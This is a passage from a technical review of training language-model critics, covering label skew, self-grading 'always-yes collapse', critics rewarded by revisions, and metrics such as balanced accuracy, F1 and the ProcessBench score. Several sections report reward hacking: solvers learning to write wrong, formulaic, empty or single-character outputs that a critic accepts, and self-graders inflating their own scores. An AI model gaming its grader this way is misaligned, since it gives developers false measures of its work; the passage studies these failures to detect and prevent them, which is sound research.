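The word "deliberately" is probably too strong. Critique-only training updates the model on its critiques, so it doesn't reward wrong solutions. It can affect solving only through the weights that the two tasks share. Critique training doesn't necessarily harm solving, either, since the run on fixed solutions raised solving accuracy by 9.5 points, and a similar run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised it from 48.2% to 55.6%. The fresh solutions may have been mostly wrong from the start, which would have pushed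 the critic toward rejection, and the resulting updates may then have damaged the solver.

It's also unclear whether the team's filter was active in this run. If it was, the labels stayed balanced, and rejecting everything earned an average of only 0.35. If it was off, turning it on might have removed the incentive to reject everything, but the filter would have run short of questions with both correct and incorrect solutions as the solver got worse. When 1% of solutions are correct and all questions are equally hard, only about 5% of questions have both kinds among their five solutions.

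Fixed solutions avoid the problem because nothing the model learns can change their labels. Joint training makes it less likely because a correct solution earns a reward of 1, which pushes the solver toward right answers. This protection weakens as critiques count for more. If a critic rejects everything and there is no filter, the two rewards add up to E + 0.7(1 − E) with one critique per solution, which rises with E. With five critiques, the total is E + 3.5(1 − E), which falls as E rises, so wrong answers would earn more reward overall.

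*V_1* (2026) warns of a similar loop in joint training of a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The critic scores two programs at a time. If the critic trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the solver may drift toward empty or trivially wrong programs, which are easy to score correctly. The paper therefore trains the critic only on pairs with at least one correct program, which tilts the labels toward "correct". For example, if two of four programs are correct, five of the six possible pairs qualify, and 60% of their labels are "correct".

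*V_1* also describes a constant verdict that can appear even when labels are balanced, where the critic gives every program a middling score. If a score v between 0 and 1 earns 1 − |v − y|, where y is the label, a constant 0.5 always earns half the reward. The paper therefore gives no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the label, so the critic must score near 0 or 1 to earn anything.

### A model that grades its own answers

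In the self-verification experiments in *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), the model's own verdicts determine the reward for its answers. The task is following instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. The mathematics tests only check that the model hasn't lost other abilities.

One model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A second model, the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B, writes several responses and judges each one against every item. The more items it marks Yes, the higher the response's reward.

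If π(y) is the probability of writing response y, and r(y) is the critic's score for it, the expected reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses. A small update changes this sum by approximately

Σ r(y)·Δπ(y) + Σ π(y)·Δr(y).

The first term comes from writing responses that score higher, and the second from giving higher scores to responses the model already writes. The second term is zero when the critic is separate and frozen. When the same weights write and score the responses, either change can raise the measured reward, and the training objective doesn't favor better responses over more generous scoring. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

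Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. A weak critic alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. When the team used the initial model as the critic for a separately trained copy, the critic was too weak to help, but the copy's score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start.

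*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies training without correctness labels, where there is no label ratio to balance. Problems affect one another in this training because they share the network's weights, and balancing the model's outputs may not be enough to prevent a collapse. When the overall imbalance in the model's answers was removed, the instability moved to another pattern shared across problems, and accuracy still suffered.

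Dash and colleagues add several safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The critic judges each checklist item several times, and the item passes if at least 75% of the votes are Yes.
- **Labeled examples.** The model also trains as a critic on responses with known labels, earning a reward when its verdict matches.
- **Replayed examples.** The team adds the model's recent responses, labeled by its own votes. An item counts as satisfied at 75% Yes or more and as failed at 37.5% or less, and the team leaves out anything in between.
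- **A penalty on Yes verdicts.** When a response fails at least one item, the objective subtracts a term that grows with the Yes rate on that response's items, apart from those with no Yes votes.

A permissive critic would mark its own mistakes as satisfied in the replayed examples, so only the known labels provide an independent standard of correctness. Those labels also need to be balanced.

If a response satisfies four checklist items and fails a fifth, the penalty also discourages the four correct Yes verdicts. If the critic marks every item Yes, every response passes its whole checklist and the penalty never applies. It can therefore slow a drift toward Yes but can't reverse a complete collapse.

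The team tested these safeguards in runs of 100 steps:

| Training | IFEval (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.89 |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Same, with penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Replayed examples added, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| Replayed examples added, 8 votes | 77.02 |

Each change adds less than a point, or roughly four prompts. The stronger penalty may have done worse because it suppressed correct Yes verdicts, as Dash and colleagues also suggest. The gain from extra votes makes sense if the critic has some skill. An item that gets a Yes with probability 0.9 passes 73% of the time with three votes and 96% of the time with eight. These runs stopped at step 100, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working until step 400, when the unprotected model had lost 19 points.

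The solver can also learn to fool the critic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own solutions first improved at reasoning, then lost accuracy sharply while its reward kept rising. The paper attributes this to the model learning to write incorrect solutions that still received a Yes. Its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Including reference answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

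### Rewarding the critic for the solver's revision

A critic's reward can also depend on what the solver does with the critique. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K with a fixed solver, which wrote a solution, read the critique and revised its answer. The critic's reward came from the revised answer, regardless of whether the critic's verdict was right.

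The team tried three versions of this reward. The last column of the table gives the probability of being correct above which approving a solution earns more reward than rejecting it. It uses the same made-up revision rates as the discussion of unequal rewards. A right answer stays right 95% of the time after an approval and 70% after a rejection, while a wrong answer becomes right 5% of the time after an approval and 20% after a rejection.

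| Reward | Right, stays right | Right, becomes wrong | Wrong, becomes right | Wrong, stays wrong | Approve above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revised answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Improvement | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Correction | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Under the revised-answer reward, approving a correct solution yields 0.25 more than rejecting it, while rejecting an incorrect one yields only 0.15 more than approving it, so the critic should be lenient. The improvement reward gives the same threshold because it only subtracts the first answer's score, which the critique can't change. Under the correction reward, approving a correct solution yields only 0.05 more than rejecting it, so the critic should be strict.

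With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. This spoiled fewer right answers but didn't correct many more wrong ones. With the correction reward, the critic became too aggressive and demanded more changes, which corrected more wrong answers but risked spoiling right ones. In all three cases, the critic's judgment improved on either correct or incorrect solutions and got worse on the other kind.

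Label skew alone can't easily explain this. The solver gets 66% of GSM8K test questions right, so if the training labels had a similar split, they would favor approval under all three rewards. Yet the correction reward produced a bias toward rejection. Balanced labels wouldn't remove these biases either, because the thresholds in the table already apply to an even split.

Xu and colleagues make a related argument for ReCrit's four weights. A reward that scores every right final answer the same can't encourage corrections without also encouraging needless changes. ReCrit's −1.0 penalty for spoiling a right answer affects the threshold. With the revision rates above, ReCrit's weights would put the threshold at 0.29, which is far more lenient than the correction reward's threshold.

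### Training the verdict before the advice

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages of 500 steps each. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for a verdict that matches the label. In the second, it earns a reward for a correct revised answer and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another. In the example above, these weights would raise the approval threshold from 0.38 to 0.44 or 0.48, closer to the even 0.5.

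The table compares the result on MATH with those of Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward the critic based only on the revised answer. Final accuracy is the solver's accuracy after revision, and discrimination is the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, both in percent.

| Critic | Final accuracy, 3B | Discrimination, 3B | Final accuracy, 7B | Discrimination, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
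| None | 36.90 | – | 45.74 | – |
| Imitation only | 44.24 | 66.51 | 51.84 | 67.59 |
| Retroformer | 44.54 | 65.11 | 52.34 | 68.03 |
| CTRL | 46.14 | 69.29 | 53.86 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 48.60 | 82.80 | 58.40 | 85.20 |

With the smaller solver, a critic that rejected everything would score 63.1% on discrimination, and Retroformer scored only two points higher. Critique-RL scored 82.80%, so its critic must have accepted at least 53% of correct solutions and rejected at least 73% of incorrect ones.

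The order of the stages seems to matter less than having a reward for the verdict at all. Without the first stage, the smaller critic reached 79.7% discrimination and 47.6% final accuracy with half as much training. Without the second stage, it reached 78.7% and 45.9%. With both stages but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second, it reached 77.7% and 47.3%. When the second stage used the correction reward and kept the verdict reward, it reached 82.0% and 47.7%, so the choice of revision reward no longer made much difference.

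The paper's appendix contains what looks like a nearly complete always-accept collapse, which Xi and colleagues don't discuss. They tested 7-billion-parameter critics on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data, with two other solvers. Both solvers got just over 21% of the answers right. The first two columns give discrimination and the last gives final accuracy, in percent:

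| Critic | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solver | Qwen2.5-72B solver | Final accuracy, R1-Distill solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything (calculated) | 21.6 | 21.4 | – |
| Imitation only | 24.4 | 23.0 | 29.8 |
| Retroformer | 22.4 | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| CTRL | 21.3 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Critique-RL | 51.1 | 46.6 | 30.4 |
| Rejects everything (calculated) | 78.4 | 78.6 | – |

Retroformer and CTRL must have accepted almost every solution, unless their verdicts were worse than random. The critic trained by imitation did nearly the same, so the bias was there before any reward, and rewarding revisions failed to correct it. Critique-RL's critic was much better but still scored far below one that rejected everything.

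With each of the four critics, the R1-Distill solver's accuracy rose by at least 7 points from 21.6%. The critiques may have contained useful advice even when they approved the solution, or the solver may have benefited from a second attempt. Either way, a revision reward can be high even when the critic almost always gives the same verdict.

### Telling these causes from label skew

A developer can separate most of these causes by tracking the solver's accuracy against reference answers, the share of each verdict, and the reward over the same steps. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause:

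| Cause | Solver's accuracy | Verdicts | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed labels | Need not fall | Move toward the more common label | Critic's reward approaches that label's share |
| Self-made wrong answers | Falls | "Incorrect" becomes more common | Critic's reward approaches its maximum |
| Model grades its own answers | Falls, perhaps after an early rise | Yes becomes more common | Solver's reward keeps rising |
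| Reward for revisions | First answers unchanged if the solver is fixed | Can move either way | Can rise without better verdicts |

Falling solver accuracy doesn't prove that the model is supplying its own wrong answers. In CoVerRL's failed baseline, the solver's first attempts got worse only after the critic had begun to reject everything. It helps to check which change came first, and to test each saved version of the critic on the same old set of solutions. If later versions reject more of those solutions, the critic's standards have changed. If rejections rise only on new solutions, the solver may just be getting worse.

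The same test can distinguish a critic that has become more permissive from a solver that has learned to write wrong solutions that the critic accepts. Suppose the critic's Yes rate rises from 60% to 95% during training. If the final critic also accepts 95% of the solutions from the start of training, the critic has become more permissive. If the original critic accepts 95% of the final solutions, the solver has changed, though both changes can happen at once.

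A small sample with independent grades may be enough to check the solver's accuracy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. When a 1.5-billion-parameter critic supplied the reward, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 450 steps. The solver had learned to make the critic accept a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

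For a critic whose reward depends on revisions, the most direct test is to change the reward and keep the solutions the same. If the preferred verdict changes with the reward, as it did for Xi and colleagues, the label ratio isn't the main cause. If the same verdict dominates under both rewards but becomes less common when the developer balances correct and incorrect solutions, the label ratio is the likelier cause.

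## Which measures reveal a one-sided critic

Common measures such as accuracy, precision and F1 make a one-sided critic hard to notice. A critic trained on skewed labels can score higher on any of them while getting worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Three critics and two label ratios

Suppose three critics judge the same solutions. Critic A is right about 75% of the correct solutions and 75% of the incorrect ones. Critic B is strict, accepting only 30% of correct solutions and rejecting 95% of incorrect ones. Critic C rejects everything. These are their scores in percent:

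| Measure | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on correct / incorrect solutions | 75 / 75 | 30 / 95 | 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy, 25% of solutions correct | 75 | 78.75 | 75 |
| Accuracy, 75% of solutions correct | 75 | 46.25 | 25 |
| Balanced accuracy, any label ratio | 75 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean of the recalls, any label ratio | 75 | 46 | 0 |
| Precision of acceptance, 25% correct | 50 | 67 | undefined |
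| Precision of acceptance, 75% correct | 90 | 95 | undefined |
| F1 with "correct" as positive, 25% correct | 60 | 41 | 0 |
| F1 with "incorrect" as positive, 25% correct | 82 | 87 | 86 |

When a quarter of the solutions are correct, B has the highest accuracy, and A ties with C. B stays ahead of A as long as fewer than about 31% of solutions are correct. If a critic changed from A into B while training on data with 25% correct solutions, its accuracy would rise by almost 4 points, and so would its average reward. A user can predict from accuracy how often the verdict will be right, but only on solutions with the same label ratio as the test set.

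Precision of acceptance measures how far a user can trust a solution that the critic has accepted. Of 400 solutions, 100 are correct. A accepts 75 correct and 75 incorrect solutions, while B accepts 30 correct and 15 incorrect ones. B's acceptances are more reliable but far fewer. If four of these solutions are drawn at random, B rejects all four about 62% of the time, compared with 15% for A. A critic could reach 100% precision by accepting one obviously correct solution and rejecting everything else.

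Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of the recalls don't depend on the label ratio. Balanced accuracy measures how well a critic separates correct from incorrect solutions, so it is 50% for any critic that accepts both at the same rate. The harmonic mean is low whenever either recall is low, so it clearly identifies C as one-sided. But it can understate the skill of a critic that leans one way. A critic that flips a coin has a harmonic mean of 50%, higher than B's 46%, even though B's verdicts carry information and random ones don't.

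The harmonic mean of a critic's recalls on correct and incorrect solutions doesn't show which way the critic leans. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the error rates of two model-based critics. One accepted 33.6% of incorrect MATH-500 solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions on other test sets but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their harmonic means are 74% and 75%, even though the first critic is lenient and the second is strict.

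Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because two recalls can leave no clear winner when each judge is ahead on one of them. Their argument for balanced accuracy starts from using a judge to compare models. If a solver gets a share x of its solutions right, a critic accepts

P1·x + (1 − P2)(1 − x)

of them. The difference between two solvers therefore shrinks by a factor of P1 + P2 − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. If one solver gets 40% right and another 50%, A's acceptance rates for them differ by 5 points and B's by 2.5, while C rejects everything from both. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks critics in the same order as J.

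Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of the simulated choices, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates from a uniform distribution, which made about half of the judges worse than guessing, so the exact percentages may not apply to real judges.

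This is a good reason to use balanced accuracy to choose among finished critics, but the two recalls are more useful during training. If J drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the critic may have become stricter, more lenient or less skilled, and each problem needs a different fix.

### F1 depends on which verdict counts as positive

F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, called the positive class. If "correct" is positive, Critic C has an F1 of 0, because it never accepts a correct solution. If "incorrect" is positive, C has a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%, which gives an F1 of 86%. That is higher than A's 82%, so ranking critics by F1 with "incorrect" as the positive class could place a constant critic above a balanced one.

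This happens because F1 does not count the items that a critic rightly places in the negative class. When "incorrect" is the positive class, those items are the correct solutions that A accepts and C rejects. C's wrong rejections lower its precision, but correct solutions are too rare here for this to matter much. When 75% of solutions are correct and "correct" is the positive class, an always-accept critic gets the same misleadingly high F1 of 86%.

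Treating the rarer label as the positive class removes this advantage, but which label is rarer can change during training as the solver improves. Even with this choice, the judge with the higher F1 can have the lower balanced accuracy. In Collot and colleagues' safety example, where 8.3% of responses are violations, one judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of safe responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had the higher F1 with violations as the positive class, as well as higher accuracy and a higher average of the two classes' F1 scores. The first had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

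### The ProcessBench score

Many papers on math critics use "F1" for a different quantity, which comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used above to test StepWiser. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. The critic must return the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on erroneous and error-free solutions. Zheng and colleagues call this F1 and use it because it penalizes both excessive criticism and failure to find errors. It doesn't use precision, so it doesn't depend on the label ratio or on a choice of positive class. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same definition and name.

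The score is also stricter than the harmonic mean of the two recalls, because it counts the rejection of an erroneous solution as correct only if the critic also locates the first error. If Critic A did so in 60% of the erroneous solutions it rejected, it would locate 45% of all first errors, and its score would be 56 instead of 75.

Zheng and colleagues tested general language models from 2024 that they had prompted, not trained, to act as critics. Some were already extremely lopsided. These are results on the MATH part of the benchmark, in percent, with each model giving the most common of eight answers:

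| Model | First error located | Error-free solution accepted | Plain average | ProcessBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.4 | 98.3 | 50.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 2.7 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

The plain average ranks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B above Qwen2.5-7B because a critic that accepts everything averages 50%, while one that rejects everything scores only when it identifies the right step. The harmonic mean removes this advantage by giving both kinds of critic a score of zero. But it gives the first two models similar scores even though one accepts almost everything and the other almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B probably rejected most erroneous solutions too, often for the wrong step, so 41.9% is a lower bound on its recall on incorrect solutions.

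Taking the most common of several answers can itself shift a critic toward acceptance. If three of eight answers are "no error" and the other five each point to a different step, "no error" wins the vote. This may explain why, when Llama-3-70B went from a single answer to voting, its acceptance rate on error-free MATH solutions rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, while the share of first errors it located fell from 21.9% to 13.0%.

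Qwen2.5-Coder-7B changed even more. With a single answer, it accepted only 25.6% of error-free solutions and located 0.2% of first errors. Blaming steps at random would have found more errors, so most of its single answers were probably unreadable. If the scoring program counts a missing verdict as a failure to accept, a critic that gives no verdict can look like one that rejects too much.

ProcessBench also shows why the source of the labels matters. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but the experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A perfect judge of reasoning would reject those solutions. If the Omni-MATH labels were based on final answers, the judge's recall on correct solutions would be only 48%, and it would look too strict.

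### Rejections that are nearly always right

A high precision of rejection can make a lenient critic look excellent. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to OlympiadBench problems. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the reported rates, assuming that those rates pool all the solutions:

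| Measure (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected solutions that were incorrect | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Accepted solutions that were incorrect | 46.3 | 44.4 |
| Accuracy | 56 | 57 |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 50 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean of the recalls | 22 | 16 |

The larger model had higher rejection precision and accuracy, but it accepted more incorrect solutions. Both models accepted over 99% of correct solutions and came close to accepting everything. This leniency came partly from the prompt, which told them to reject only for a specific error that changes the answer and to accept when in doubt, so these results don't show that the models had an always-accept bias of their own.

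They caught few errors, which limited what a solver could learn from them. Xu and colleagues propose a training method that ignores accepted solutions and only makes rejected ones less likely. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was right. In eight tests on code and logic puzzles, where the automatic checks caught at least a third of wrong solutions, the method beat GRPO by 3.0 to 6.7 points. On OlympiadBench, it gained 0.9 points with the smaller model and lost 0.5 with the larger. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a method that works by suppressing rejected solutions needs enough of them.

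### Which error costs more when a critic supplies the reward

Youden's J also matters when a critic's verdicts are the reward for training a solver. If the critic's errors are random within each class, the average reward for a correct solution exceeds that for an incorrect one by J. The learning signal is therefore proportional to J, and the proportionality is exact when the trainer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. By this measure, A's signal is twice as strong as B's, and C provides none. Whether the errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections makes no difference.

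Experiments only partly support this equality. Gupta and Joshi report a test by Rad and colleagues on code generation with J fixed at 0.3. The solver scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. This suggests that wrong acceptances lower the score more, but the gap is small.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried to compare false negatives and false positives more fully. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using unit tests as the checker, and varied the two error rates separately from 5% to 50%. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the solver's best score was 0.896. With the rates swapped, it was 0.878. This difference alone does not establish that false positives do more harm.

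Plesner and colleagues explain why that conclusion would be wrong. For each group of 16 responses, their program randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a fail and, separately, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these changes happened, all the responses got the same result, so the solver learned nothing from the group. If both happened, the rewards were inverted. When one change has a rate of 50% and the other 5%, 47.5% of groups stay intact, 2.5% are inverted and 50% lose their signal, regardless of which change has the higher rate. This symmetry remains almost exact with a fixed penalty for responses without a code block.

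Differences between swapped settings in this experiment are therefore essentially chance, but they are not negligible. With rates of 50% and 15%, and only one run per setting, the run with more false positives scored 2.6 points higher. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Rad and colleagues, but a single gap of 1.4 points deserves some caution.

Plesner and colleagues also warn against reading too much into precision. They trained two solvers, each with a language model as its judge. The solver with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.704, and the one with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. Both judges recognized over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. This difference does not necessarily explain the worse result, because each judge assessed its own solver's programs, and a weaker solver lowers a judge's precision.

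A critic that accepts 92% of correct solutions and rejects 70% of incorrect ones has an acceptance precision of 88% when 70% of the solutions are correct, but 67% when 40% are, even though its recall on each class is the same. A fair comparison of two judges would give them the same set of programs. Plesner and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a general preference for precision over recall.

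Wrong acceptances are still a concern when a solver can learn to produce them. In one case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, training against a judge with a yes-or-no verdict collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, mostly because the solver learned to submit empty answers. A solver can't exploit wrong rejections this way, because they earn it no reward, but they can slow learning or lower the final result. *TinyV* (2025), another study in the survey, corrected some of a rule-based checker's wrong rejections, and the solver's score rose from 51.8 to 54.5.

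When a critic supplies rewards, which type of error does more harm depends on what the solver can exploit. Critic B may be safer if A's extra wrong acceptances share a pattern that the solver can find. If those errors are random, the solver should learn faster from A.

### A fixed critic's recalls can still change

Recall on correct and incorrect solutions depends on which solutions the critic sees, though not on the label ratio itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a critic whose recall on incorrect solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the solvers it judged got stronger. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A test on easy problems with a weak solver would have made this critic look much better than it was later in training.

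Optimizing a solver against a checker can have the same effect. On a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues found that the same public unit tests caught a smaller share of the solver's wrong programs after GRPO training than before.

A low initial error rate isn't enough either. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies a checker that wrongly accepts numerical answers close to the right one. When the experimenters halved the range of accepted answers and placed it entirely on one side of the true value, the checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at first. But training ended worse, apparently because the solver learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

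### What to report

Four counts are enough to calculate every measure in the first table: correct solutions accepted, correct solutions rejected, incorrect solutions accepted and incorrect solutions rejected. A useful report on a trained critic would include these counts and the following:

- The label ratio in the training data and the test set, along with the source of the labels. The number of solutions with each label also matters, since a recall of 75% measured on 50 correct solutions has a standard error of about 6 points.
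- Both recalls at regular intervals during training, measured on a fixed set of solutions and on the current solver's output.
- The share of each verdict, with unreadable verdicts counted separately. Developers can track this without labels, so it can give an early warning between full tests.
- The scores of an always-accept and an always-reject critic on the same test, for every measure reported.
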